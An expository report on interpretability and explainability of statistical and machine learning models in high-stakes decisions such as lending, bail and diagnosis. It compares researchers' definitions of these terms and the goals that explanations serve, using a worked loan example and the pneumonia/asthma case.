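# Interpretability and explainability in statistical learning for high-stakes decisions: definitions and goals

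## Learned predictions in high-stakes decisions

In statistics and machine learning, interpretability and explainability concern whether people can understand what a model does with its data, and how to help them when they cannot. They matter most when a prediction about a person feeds into a decision about that person, as when a bank predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan, a court predicts whether a defendant will return for trial, or a hospital predicts whether a scan shows disease. An interpretable model is one whose designers have restricted its form so that its intended user can follow how it reaches an output. An explanation is a statement to someone about why a model produced an output or how it behaves. Usage varies a good deal, and Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in their review of methods, *Interpretability and Explainability*, found that machine learning researchers do not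 agree on what interpretability means.

### Fitting a model to past cases

A hypothetical lender wants to predict default, meaning failure to repay. Its records of past loans show whether each borrower repaid, along with two yes/no facts that the lender knew when the borrower applied. These facts, called features, are whether the applicant had high debt and whether the applicant had made a late payment. Default, the outcome the lender wants to predict, is called the target.

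A learning algorithm takes these past cases, the training examples, and returns a rule that maps any combination of features to an output. Fitting, or training, is the search for the rule whose outputs come closest to the recorded outcomes. A familiar way to measure the error is least squares, which *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, gives as its simple example. With least squares, the algorithm picks the score *r* that minimizes the sum of (*r*(*x*) − *y*)² over all past cases, where *x* stands for the features of a case and *y* is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if not.

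Two yes/no features make only four kinds of applicant, so fitting comes down to counting. The least-squares score for each kind is simply the share of past borrowers of that kind who defaulted. Suppose the counting gives these figures, and that the lender refuses any loan whose predicted default is above 0.35:

| High debt | Late payment | Predicted probability of default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
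| No | No | 0.10 | Grant |
| Yes | No | 0.30 | Grant |
| No | Yes | 0.20 | Grant |
| Yes | Yes | 0.60 | Refuse |

One applicant has both high debt and a late payment. The model outputs 0.60 for this person, and the lender refuses the loan. These numbers are made up, and a real credit model would have many more features.

Counting past borrowers of each kind stops working when there are many features. Twenty yes/no features make over a million kinds of applicant, and no lender has past borrowers of every kind. To make predictions for combinations missing from the data, the algorithm must rely on assumptions about how the features relate to the outcome, and these assumptions differ between kinds of model.

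### Kinds of model

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Weights that match the first three rows of the table (a baseline of 0.10, plus 0.20 for high debt and 0.10 for a late payment) give the refused applicant 0.40, well below 0.60. The model cannot capture the extra harm of two features occurring together unless someone adds a term for the combination.

A points scorecard is a linear model simple enough to work out on paper. It assigns a small whole number of points to each of a few features and uses a key to convert the total into a risk. The lender could reproduce the whole table by giving 2 points for high debt and 1 for a late payment, and reading totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3 as risks of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60.

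A decision tree is a series of questions, each depending on the last answer, that ends in a prediction. Two questions are enough for the lender's decisions: is debt high, and if so, has there been a late payment?

An ensemble of trees averages or adds up the outputs of many trees, often hundreds. Each tree may be easy to read, but the ensemble's prediction depends on a path through every tree.

A neural network passes the features through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. A network can have millions of weights or far more, and a single weight rarely means anything by itself.

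### Why error is measured on held-out cases

A flexible enough model can match every past case and still be useless for predicting new ones. The standard precaution is to split the records into a training set and a test set before fitting the model. The algorithm may use the training set freely, but the analyst uses the test set only to judge the finished model. The aim is generalisation, which *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, defines as finding rules that fit the available data and also apply to unseen cases.

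Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that a model's fit to past cases can reveal little about how well it will predict new ones. They trained a neural network with about 1.6 million weights to sort the small pictures in the CIFAR10 collection into ten classes. Then they replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same network again. With the true labels, it got 100 percent of the training pictures and 85.75 percent of the test pictures right. With random labels, it matched the labels on 100 percent of the training pictures but got only 9.78 percent of the test pictures right, about what guessing would give. A network trained on about a million images with random labels from a thousand categories still reached 95.20 percent training accuracy.

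Models trained on random labels reached a training error close to zero, which a simple set of rules could not have achieved. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the older expectation this contradicts, that models do well on new cases because the set of rules they can express is in effect simple. Neither a model's size nor its fit to old data is enough to tell how well it will do on new cases, so someone has to measure that.

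A test set represents future cases only if both come from the same process, and people's circumstances change, as do the forms and machines that record them. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* reports that when researchers move from one dataset to another, the ranking of models tends to stay the same but their accuracy figures change, even between similar datasets. This is reassuring for someone choosing among models, but less so for a lender whose threshold depends on a predicted probability of 0.35 matching the actual frequency. Lenders also have no outcomes for the applicants they refuse, who never get the chance to repay or default. Much of the dispute over black boxes is about whether fuller validation, up to trials in real use, can solve such problems.

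### From a probability to a decision

The model outputs a probability of default, and the lender must choose the threshold above which to refuse a loan. If default counts as the "positive" outcome, a false positive is a refused applicant who would have repaid, and a false negative is a borrower who defaults. *Classification* shows that when these two mistakes cost the same, the rule with the fewest errors refuses everyone whose probability of default is above one half. When the costs differ, the lender needs a different threshold.

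If a lender earns *G* on a repaid loan and loses *L* on a default, lending to someone with default probability *p* earns (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* on average, and refusing earns nothing. Refusing is therefore better when *p* is above *G*/(*G* + *L*). A threshold of 0.35 suits a lender that loses about 1.9 times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. If that ratio rose above 2.33, the threshold would fall below 0.30, and the lender would start to refuse people with high debt and a clean payment record, even though the model had not changed.

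A full answer to "why was I refused?" has two parts, an estimate of risk and a choice about which errors to tolerate. The choice is a judgment about how serious each type of error is, and understanding the model will not show whether that judgment was fair. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University treat loans and pretrial release as one problem, in which the bad outcome may be a default, a missed court date or a new arrest, and the best threshold depends on how serious each type of error is. The notes add that the true risk is unknown, and that the decision-maker has only a score, which may or may not estimate it well.

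The consequences of errors also explain why overall accuracy, the share of cases a model gets right, can mislead. *Classification* gives the example of a model that always predicts no fatal traffic accident for a person in the coming year. Such a model is almost always right but useless for assessing risk. Analysts therefore also report the rate of each kind of error, or a summary called the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

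### Two senses of black box

A black box is a model whose user cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes two reasons for this, which can both apply to the same model. The model may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, like a large neural network, or it may be proprietary, so that the owner could show how it works but chooses not to.

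Two tools from American criminal courts show that secrecy and complexity are separate matters. The Public Safety Assessment is a points scorecard for pretrial release. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), it uses nine factors to predict whether a defendant will miss court, be arrested again or be arrested for a violent crime. Researchers chose the factors by analysing about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions. The points are public, so a defence lawyer can quickly check a score by hand. In *PSA Scoring Grids*, from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, one missed court date in the past two years adds 2 points to the failure-to-appear score, and two or more add 4. For a defendant with no other points, a single recent missed date moves the result from 1 to 3 on a six-point scale, where lower is better.

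COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, combines more than 130 factors in a secret calculation. Rudin reads its documentation as describing a model that people could interpret if they were allowed to see it. On that reading, COMPAS is a black box only because its calculation is secret. The secrecy also means that people outside the company cannot easily recheck a score. If 1 percent of entries contained typing errors and the errors were independent, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries would contain at least one. Rudin reports that such mistakes have sometimes determined bail decisions.

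Secrecy and complexity also have different remedies. A court order or a change of contract could end secrecy, but neither would make a network of a million weights easier to follow. Outsiders who can inspect a complicated model know its features and form and can experiment on it, whereas they may not even be able to submit a test case to a secret one. Rudin also points out that competitors could reverse-engineer a very simple secret model, which gives its owner a reason to make it more complicated.

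*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) recounts that the sociologist Jenna Burrell had earlier listed the technical illiteracy of the person looking as a third source of opacity, alongside scale and secrecy. A linear model that is transparent to a statistician may be impenetrable to the applicant it scores, which is why the definition above mentions the user.

### What makes a decision high-stakes

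Many models do not need to be explained. Marcinkevičs and Vogt give mail sorting and film recommendations as examples where the problem is familiar and a mistake has no serious consequences. A decision is high-stakes when an error can do a person serious harm that is hard to undo.

The EU AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk because a score can determine access to housing, electricity and telecommunications, and may perpetuate past discrimination. In bail decisions, an error can jail someone who would have returned to court or release someone who goes on to commit a crime. Rudin adds that when a faulty risk score lengthens a prison sentence, the prisoner bears the harm rather than the company that produced the score, so the company has less reason to be careful than the prisoner would like.

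In diagnosis, a wrong prediction can mean missed disease or needless treatment, and such errors can be hard to spot. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which was printed on some of the images and indicated the type of X-ray machine. Held-out images from the same hospitals would carry the same word, so testing on them would not have exposed the problem.

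The EU AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI in *Annex III*. They include evaluating creditworthiness (but not detecting financial fraud), some assessments of the risk of reoffending, helping judges apply the law, and triaging emergency patients. Diagnostic software can also count as high-risk if it is part of a regulated product such as a medical device. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules for the listed uses apply from 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products from 2 August 2028.

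Suppose the refused applicant asks the lender for a reason. Some people hold that anyone subject to a decision of this weight is owed an explanation, and others that it depends on what the explanation would be good for. If the lender blames the combination of high debt and a late payment, people still need a way to judge whether that explanation is good. It might describe the model accurately but not help the applicant, or satisfy the applicant but misdescribe the model. Testing the model might be an alternative to explaining it. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* reports the view that people can establish a black box's reliability without understanding its inner workings. A lender who took that view would answer the applicant with the model's error rates.

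## How researchers define interpretability and explainability

Statisticians have long disagreed about whether a model need only predict well or should also help people understand the world. A lender who responds to a refused applicant by citing the model's error rates is treating good prediction as enough.

### Statisticians on prediction and understanding

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, described nature as a black box that turns features into outcomes, and divided statisticians into two cultures. Those in the data modeling culture assume a form for the inside of the box, such as a linear equation plus random noise, estimate its weights from data, and interpret those weights as facts about nature. Those in the algorithmic modeling culture treat the inside as unknown and look for any function that predicts new cases well. Breiman guessed that 98 percent of statisticians belonged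 to the first culture and 2 percent, including himself, to the second.

Breiman used "interpretability" to mean roughly simplicity. He gave a single decision tree an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and a forest of 100 trees an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. On a letter-recognition dataset, the single tree misclassified 12.4 percent of the test cases and the forest 3.4 percent. But he had also seen that a readable model can be useful. When he showed a decision tree about delays in criminal cases to a room of Colorado judges, he overheard one say he had known that a certain district was dragging its feet.

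Breiman nonetheless thought it was a mistake to frame the problem as a choice between accuracy and interpretability. He wrote that the goal "is not interpretability, but accurate information" about how features and outcomes are related. One of his examples used the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 features for each. Logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability, misclassified 17.4 percent of held-out cases, and its weights indicated that features 7 and 11 were the most important. With only those two features, its error rose to 22.9 percent, worse than the 20.6 percent that comes from predicting that everyone survives. A random forest, an ensemble of decision trees each grown with some randomness, had an error of 12.3 percent. Breiman scrambled one feature at a time and found that the forest's errors rose most for features 12 and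 17. A forest given either one alone had an error of 14.3 percent. The exact figures are uncertain with so few patients, but the logistic regression, which doctors could read, had apparently given them misleading information about the disease.

The comments published with Breiman's paper differ on interpretability. The statistician David Cox replied that people often want predictions for conditions unlike those in the data, which is risky without some understanding of the underlying process. He wanted each of a model's main parameters to have a clear meaning in the subject being studied. Bruce Hoadley, of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, reported that his clients insisted on interpretable functions and that the company sometimes had to wait for lawyers and regulators to approve a scorecard. He called its products very interpretable, although the more sophisticated ones divided borrowers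 into 10 to 20 segments and used up to 100 characteristics. Few applicants could follow a scorecard of that size, so Hoadley must have meant interpretable to professionals.

Twenty years later, Eloyan (2021), in *Considerations Across Three Cultures*, counted three cultures because the algorithmic modelers had split into people who build interpretable algorithms and people who build complex ones that they may or may not explain.

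Efron (2020), in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, separated three things that people want from a statistical model. Prediction is guessing the outcome of a new case. Estimation is recovering the true relationship that noise obscures. Attribution is deciding which individual features matter, traditionally with a significance test. (This is different from feature attribution, which gives each feature a share in one model's output.)

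A small calculation by Efron shows why accurate prediction is weak evidence of accurate estimation or attribution. With 25 measurements from a normal distribution with unknown mean and a variance of 1, the sample average estimates the true mean with an expected squared error of 1/25, or 0.04. The sample median's expected squared error is about 0.063, which is 57 percent worse. When each is used to predict a 26th measurement, that measurement's own variance of 1 is added to both errors. They become 1.04 and about 1.063, a difference of only 2 percent.

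Efron found something similar with real data. He trained a random forest on the activity of 6,033 genes in 51 men, some with prostate cancer. The forest used 348 of the genes and misclassified only one of 51 other men. Efron then deleted those genes and trained a new forest, which used 364 different genes and made no errors. When he deleted those as well, a third forest made one error. A list of the genes the first forest used would describe that forest accurately but would be a poor guide to which genes matter in prostate cancer.

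Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, tried to bring these concerns into one definition. For them, interpretable machine learning is the use of models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in data, and knowledge is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into a chosen problem. They judge an interpretation by three standards:

- Predictive accuracy is how well the model captures the relationships in the data. Average error on held-out cases is not enough, since a model may do much worse on one class of cases than on others.
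- Descriptive accuracy is how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned.
- Relevancy is whether the interpretation gives its audience insight into the problem. A patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want something different from the same genetic model.

The loan example shows that a model can have one kind of accuracy without the other. The linear model of the lender's data is easy to describe exactly, so its descriptive accuracy is perfect, but it puts the refused applicant's risk at 0.40 instead of 0.60. The four-line table gets this risk right, but someone could still describe it inaccurately by saying that high debt adds 20 percentage points of risk. That is true of people with a clean payment record, whose risk goes from 0.10 to 0.30. For people with a late payment, high debt adds 40 points, from 0.20 to 0.60.

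Murdoch and colleagues add that these relationships are generally not causal. An interpretation may suggest a cause, but confirming one requires other methods, ideally an experiment.

### Definitions from machine learning

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers called models interpretable without defining the term. He concluded that it covers several distinct ideas, which he sorted into two groups. Transparency concerns how a model works, and post hoc interpretability concerns what else people can learn from a model after it is trained. He distinguished three levels of transparency.

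A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton noted that for a decision tree this could mean working through the whole tree or only the path that one case follows, and the tree can grow much faster than the path. A tree with 12 yes/no questions in a row can have 4,096 endings. An applicant could follow her own path in a minute, but an auditor would need about a week to understand the whole tree. Lipton also denied that any family of models is inherently interpretable. A deep tree or a linear model with thousands of features may be harder to follow than a small neural network.

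Decomposability requires each of a model's inputs, parameters and calculations to have an intuitive explanation, which rules out models whose features are anonymous or heavily processed. Lipton warned against taking such explanations at face value. For example, in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

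Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a single solution, even on a new dataset. Lipton wrote that no such guarantee existed for deep learning.

Post hoc interpretability includes explanations in words, pictures of what a network responds to, and similar past cases. Lipton pointed out that people are interpretable only in this sense. They give reasons for their decisions, but the process that produces the reasons may be separate from the one that produced the decision. He worried that developers would end up optimizing explanations to be plausible, much as admissions officers have cited "leadership" to hide discrimination.

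Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain things to people or present them in understandable terms. They start from a dictionary definition and admit that explanation still lacks a formal one. They criticize other researchers for assuming they would know interpretability when they saw it. That approach can't settle whether a model with few features is easier to understand than one that compares each case with a few typical examples. They want experiments to determine what "understandable" means.

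Tim Miller, a computer scientist who brought social science research on explanation into the field, adopted Or Biran and Courtenay Cotton's definition of interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. Interpretability in this sense depends on what the observer understands. The definition is stricter than one that requires only presenting something in understandable terms, because an observer can understand a false explanation without understanding the cause.

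Rudin distinguishes models that are built to be interpretable from explanations added to black boxes. An interpretable model usually has a constrained form that makes it useful to someone or consistent with what people know about the subject. A lender, for example, might fit a model under the constraint that an extra late payment never lowers the predicted risk. Rudin describes, and dislikes, the use of "explanation" for a second model that reproduces most of a black box's behavior. Because the second model may reach the same outputs from different features, Rudin would rather call many of these explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

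### How usage conflicts

Many researchers treat interpretability and explainability as synonyms. Those who distinguish them disagree about which term means what. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that uses a distinction like Rudin's, states that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability and vice versa, which makes the literature hard to follow even for specialists.

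*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), bases the distinction on experimental psychology. An interpretation tells someone what an output means for a decision, given their goals and background knowledge. An explanation describes the mechanism that produced the output, often so that an engineer can fix it. Broniatowski's example is a car's "check engine" light. The explanation might be that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, while the interpretation for the driver is that the car needs a mechanic.

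Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, use the words in almost the opposite way. For them, interpretability concerns a model's structure, meaning whether people can understand or approximate its inner workings. Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable whatever the value of the gravitational constant, because the equation keeps the same form. Explainability concerns scientific content, meaning whether people can connect what the model has learned to existing knowledge of the field. A physicist may be able to display the patterns that a layer of a neural network has learned but be unable to relate them to anything physical. The network is then interpretable to some degree but not explainable.

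What Broniatowski calls explanation is close to what Gambhir and colleagues call interpretability. But the two accounts would still differ if the labels were swapped. Gambhir and colleagues hold that some interpretation of a model must always come before explanation, whereas Broniatowski's driver understands what the light means without knowing anything about fuel flow.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use "interpretability" to mean reverse-engineering trained neural networks to work out what computations the weights carry out. Gambhir and colleagues count this as a major part of interpretability. In Rudin's terms, it would be the study of a black box, because nobody restricted the network's form to make it readable.

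Even Lipton's terms have changed meaning. He applied "algorithmic transparency" to the training procedure. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies it to the procedure a trained model uses to produce its output, such as finding the most similar past case and copying its label. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which cites Lipton, it means that the mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. A neural network with a million published weights would seem to meet that standard, though Lipton used neural networks as his example of models that lack algorithmic transparency.

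*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) nests the three levels, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This does not follow from Lipton's definitions. If a bank publishes a three-line rule about features named only V1 and V2, the rule is simulatable because anyone can do the arithmetic, but it is not decomposable because nobody can say what the parts mean.

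### Three models under each definition

The differences between the definitions are easier to see when they are all applied to the same three cases. The first is the four-line loan table. The second is an ensemble of 500 trees that uses many more features. Its owner has published the trees and all the code. The third is the same ensemble with a feature attribution report, which shows each applicant how much each feature contributed to the score. None of the researchers judged these cases, so the verdicts come from applying the wording of each definition.

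| Definition | Loan table | 500 trees, published code | 500 trees with attribution report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton: simulatability | Yes | No | No |
| Lipton: decomposability | Yes | Partly: each question is readable | Partly: the report leaves the parts as they were |
| Lipton: algorithmic transparency | Yes | Depends on the training method | Depends on the training method |
| *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*: algorithmic transparency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
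| Lipton: post hoc interpretability | Not needed | No | Yes, if the report achieves a stated aim |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim: interpretability | Yes | Not for most people | Yes, if readers understand the report |
| Miller, Biran and Cotton: interpretability | High | Low | Higher, if the report is faithful |
| Murdoch and colleagues: interpretable machine learning | Yes, if the table predicts well | Not until someone extracts knowledge from it | Yes, if model and report are accurate and the audience gains insight |
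| Rudin: kind of model | Interpretable | Black box | Explained black box |
| Broniatowski: interpretation | Yes: it shows the risk and the decision | No | Only if the report says what the score means for the reader |
| Broniatowski: explanation | Yes | Yes, for a specialist | Yes, for a specialist |
| Gambhir and colleagues: interpretability | Yes | Slight | Partial, if the report approximates the model well |
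| Gambhir and colleagues: explainability | Yes, if the pattern fits what is known about credit | Not yet | Possible, if the contributions fit what is known about credit |

Everyone can accept the loan table as interpretable, at least if it predicts well. Publishing the ensemble's code satisfies only definitions that require the mechanism to be open to someone with enough skill and time. An applicant would learn little from downloading its 500 trees.

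The definitions disagree most about the attribution report. It does not improve simulatability, because it does not help anyone calculate the score faster. The definitions that the report can satisfy nearly always set a condition, and the conditions differ. Doshi-Velez and Kim's wording, taken literally, requires that people understand the report. Murdoch and colleagues also require that the report describe the model accurately and that the model describe the data accurately. A clear and convincing report that misdescribes the ensemble could therefore meet Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition but not Murdoch and colleagues', and a lender who tested only whether applicants understood the report would not discover the error.

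### Which disagreements are real

Some of the disagreement is only about terminology. Murdoch and colleagues' term "post hoc interpretability" and Rudin's term "explainable machine learning" cover much the same procedures. People who disagree about the label can still agree about what a procedure computes and how often it is wrong. The various meanings of "algorithmic transparency" also cause no problem once writers say which one they mean, as Lipton asked.

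A deeper disagreement is whether interpretability is a property of a model or a relation between a model and its audience. For example, a statistician can follow a linear model with 30 weights, but most loan applicants cannot. If a definition makes this model interpretable to the statistician but not to those applicants, interpretability is a relation, and nobody can establish it by inspecting the model alone. A regulator could check interpretability without consulting applicants if the definition gives the same result for every reader.

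Lipton's definition of simulatability requires that a person be able to work through a model's calculations in "reasonable time", but it doesn't specify which person. Lipton argued that human abilities are limited enough for "reasonable time" to be uncertain by only several orders of magnitude. That is still a wide range, since a week is about four orders of magnitude longer than a minute. Rudin similarly justifies models with few features on the grounds that people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. Such limits help to rule out models that no one can hold in mind, such as one with 500 trees. They are less help in showing that a model is interpretable, since someone who has never used a formula may not understand even a short one.

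Gambhir and colleagues come closest to treating interpretability as a property of the model alone, since they say it is primarily a feature of the model's form. But they also call it a user-defined concept and describe it in terms of a user's ability to compute or approximate the model. A relational definition, which refers to the reader as well as the model, therefore seems hard to avoid. Tree depth or the number of features can serve as a proxy for what a given kind of reader can do, but only when there is evidence that the two are related.

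Researchers also differ over whether the goal is to understand the model or the world. Breiman wanted information about nature, and Murdoch and colleagues want knowledge about relationships in data. Rudin says that "explanation" in this field refers to how a model works, not how the world works. The distinction matters in Efron's prostate cancer example, where three accurate random forests had no genes in common and each would have supported a different account of the disease.

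Why the model gave a refused applicant a score of 0.60 is a separate question from why people like that applicant default. The lender can answer the first by removing the late payment from the form and running the model again. The score falls to 0.30, so the late payment affected the output. This does not explain why people default, because deleting an entry from a form does not change anyone's ability to repay. In a real example from Lipton, borrowers can improve their debt ratio, and with it their credit score, by requesting higher credit limits without changing their spending.

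The kind of understanding that matters depends on who needs it. A scientist learns little about nature from a faithful account of a model that predicts poorly. But a defendant who wants to challenge a risk score needs a faithful account even more if the model predicts poorly, because she could use it to show that. The definition by Murdoch and colleagues requires good prediction, so it suits the scientist better than the defendant.

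### Whether a general definition is possible

Rudin argues that interpretability depends on the domain, so it can't have an all-purpose definition. For example, using few features is a useful sign that a model of tabular loan records is interpretable, but this isn't true in every field. Lipton takes a similar position because the literature uses the term in various ways, and asks researchers to state which definition they are using whenever they make a claim about interpretability.

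These arguments show that no single measurement will work everywhere, but the word could still have a general meaning. Safety can be defined even though what makes a bridge safe differs from what makes a drug safe. Doshi-Velez and Kim's sentence about presenting things in understandable terms to a human is general enough to cover a loan table and an X-ray classifier, but it leaves almost everything unspecified.

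A definition of interpretability is more definite when it specifies who should understand what, and what they should then be able to do. In these terms, Lipton's simulatability means that an ordinary person can reproduce a model's output by hand, and Broniatowski's interpretation means that an end user can act sensibly on an output. A rule that late payments never lower the predicted risk also fits this form, because it lets a borrower know one thing about the model for certain while the rest remains obscure. This general form can't rank two models that different people understand for different purposes, and Rudin and Lipton are right on that narrower point. A lender that advertises an "interpretable" model says very little unless it specifies who can understand the model and for what task.

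This report continues to use "interpretable model" in a sense close to Rudin's but narrower, because the model's constraints must let its intended user follow it. An explanation may be true or false, and a post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure after training. Faithfulness means what Murdoch and colleagues call descriptive accuracy, which is how well an explanation captures what the model has learned. A faithful explanation of a lender's model may therefore be quite wrong about why people default.

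## What explanations are meant to achieve

A lender may want to know how a model works even when its test results are excellent. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that this makes sense when people cannot write down everything they want from a model. High stakes alone do not create the need. For example, they think aircraft collision avoidance systems need no explanations because engineers have studied the problem well and validated the systems in real use.

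### Incomplete problems

Doshi-Velez and Kim use the term incompleteness for cases where the formal problem given to a learning algorithm leaves out something that matters, so a score computed from that problem cannot reveal the omission. They distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty, such as not knowing exactly where a missile is, which engineers can quantify and reason about.

In the loan example, if the refused applicant's predicted risk of 0.60 comes from 100 similar borrowers, its standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 0.05, and the true rate is probably between 0.50 and 0.70. With 10,000 borrowers, the margin of error shrinks to about 0.01 either way. Suppose the lender also thinks it is unfair to penalize people for payments they missed while in hospital, but its records don't give reasons for late payments. The margin of error does not measure this unfairness, and data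 on more borrowers like these would not reduce the unfairness.

Doshi-Velez and Kim list five situations in which problems are incomplete:

- Scientific understanding: a researcher wants knowledge, but nobody can fully specify in advance what would count as knowledge.
- Safety: nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, so nobody can test them all.
- Ethics: people may be unable to turn their idea of fairness into a formula, or may not have thought of a particular bias.
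- Mismatched objectives: the algorithm optimizes a stand-in for the real goal. A clinical system might optimize cholesterol control and ignore whether patients will stick to the treatment.
- Trade-offs: two goals, such as privacy and accurate prediction, may each have a precise definition, but people don't know how much of one they must give up for the other.

This argument shows that a good test score may not be enough, but not that people need an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim call explanations one of several ways to make the gaps visible. Another option is to fill the gap. A lender worried about refusing one group too often can count refusals by group without explaining anything, and Doshi-Velez and Kim note that research on fairness and privacy flourished once researchers had formal definitions. Explanations are most useful for problems that nobody has thought to measure, and then only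 if a reader of the explanation recognizes the problem.

### Lipton's five goals

Lipton had made a similar argument a year earlier. Standard performance measures use only a model's predictions and the true outcomes, so anyone who also asks for an interpretation must want something those measures leave out. He found five such goals in the literature: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions.

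Causality here means using a model to generate hypotheses about causes, which scientists can then test. Transferability means working in conditions unlike those of the training data, including conditions that have changed because people use the model. Informativeness means giving a human decision-maker more than the model's output. Lipton compares this to a doctoral student asking her adviser where to submit a paper. If the adviser only names a conference, she can't combine his knowledge with her own.

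On fairness, Lipton points out that accuracy and AUC offer little assurance that a score predicting reoffending does not discriminate by race. He adds that people can contest a decision only if the explanation makes claims they could show to be false and there is some way to change the decision when they do.

Lipton found papers as vague about these goals as about the definition. The goals can also conflict. Transparent models might win doctors' trust in the short term but slow improvements in health care if they predict less well. He asked researchers who offer post hoc explanations to state a clear objective and show evidence that the explanations achieve it.

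### Who needs to do what

The goal of an explanation is easier to state once we know who it is for. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments with users, reports a common division of recipients into model developers, business owners, decision-makers, affected people and regulators. The table adds scientists and leaves out business owners, whose interest in compliance overlaps with that of regulators.

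| Recipient | Goal | What they must be able to do afterwards | Information this takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Find faults | Identify a pattern that will cause harm in use, and correct it | How the model uses each feature across many cases, and how the data came about |
| Decision-maker, such as a doctor or loan officer | Judge when to rely on advice | Follow the advice when it is right and override it when it is wrong | Reasons to compare with their own knowledge of the case, and the model's error rate on similar cases |
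| Affected person | Change or challenge a decision | Take steps that lead to a different decision, or point out a mistake | The facts used, the changes that would alter the decision, and how to get a review |
| Auditor or regulator | Check conduct | Decide whether the model and its owner meet a legal or ethical standard | The model's behavior across groups, and records of how the owner tested it |
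| Scientist | Learn about the world | State a hypothesis about the subject and test it | How the model's patterns relate to the data, with margins of error and any causal assumptions |

These are roles, and one person may have several. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) warns that sorting people by job title can separate those who want the same thing. A doctor acts as an auditor when helping a hospital choose a model, and as a decision-maker with little time to read when at a bedside. The roles also call for explanations of different scope. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that someone who wants a justification for one decision needs a local explanation, which covers that decision, while someone looking for bias needs a global one, which covers the model's general behavior.

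An explanation that works for one recipient can fail another. If a lender tells a refused applicant that she would have got the loan without a late payment, she knows which entry to check for a mistake. But an auditor learns almost nothing from this explanation about how the lender treats other applicants.

An explanation can hide what an auditor is looking for. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, imagine a bank that tells a rejected applicant she needed a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan. The bank does not tell her that changing her recorded gender to male would also have been enough to get the loan. The reasons it gave are true, so checking their faithfulness would reveal nothing wrong.

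A true explanation may also mislead the person who receives it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old applicant who learns that she would get a loan if her account balance were $14,000 instead of $4,000. She plans to save the difference over two years. By then she will be older and may earn more, and if the bank's model is complicated, $14,000 might no longer be enough. The explanation was correct for her present application, but she took it as advice about the future.

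### The pneumonia models

The best-known case of finding a fault by reading a model comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression.

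The project also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules. One rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. Caruana (2017) adds in the lecture slides *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

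The records therefore showed how often asthmatic patients died when they received intensive care. To decide whether to admit them, a hospital needs to know how often they would die at home. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 percent of asthmatic patients die in intensive care and 25 percent would die at home, while 11 percent of other patients die. A model trained on the records predicts a 5 percent risk of death for asthmatic patients, so a hospital that relies on it sends them home.

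Testing the model on held-out records would not reveal the danger. The asthmatic patients in the test set also went to intensive care, and about 5 percent of them died, as the model predicted. A corrected model that put their risk at 25 percent would do worse on this test. Testing on records from a second hospital with the same treatment policy would give the same misleading result.

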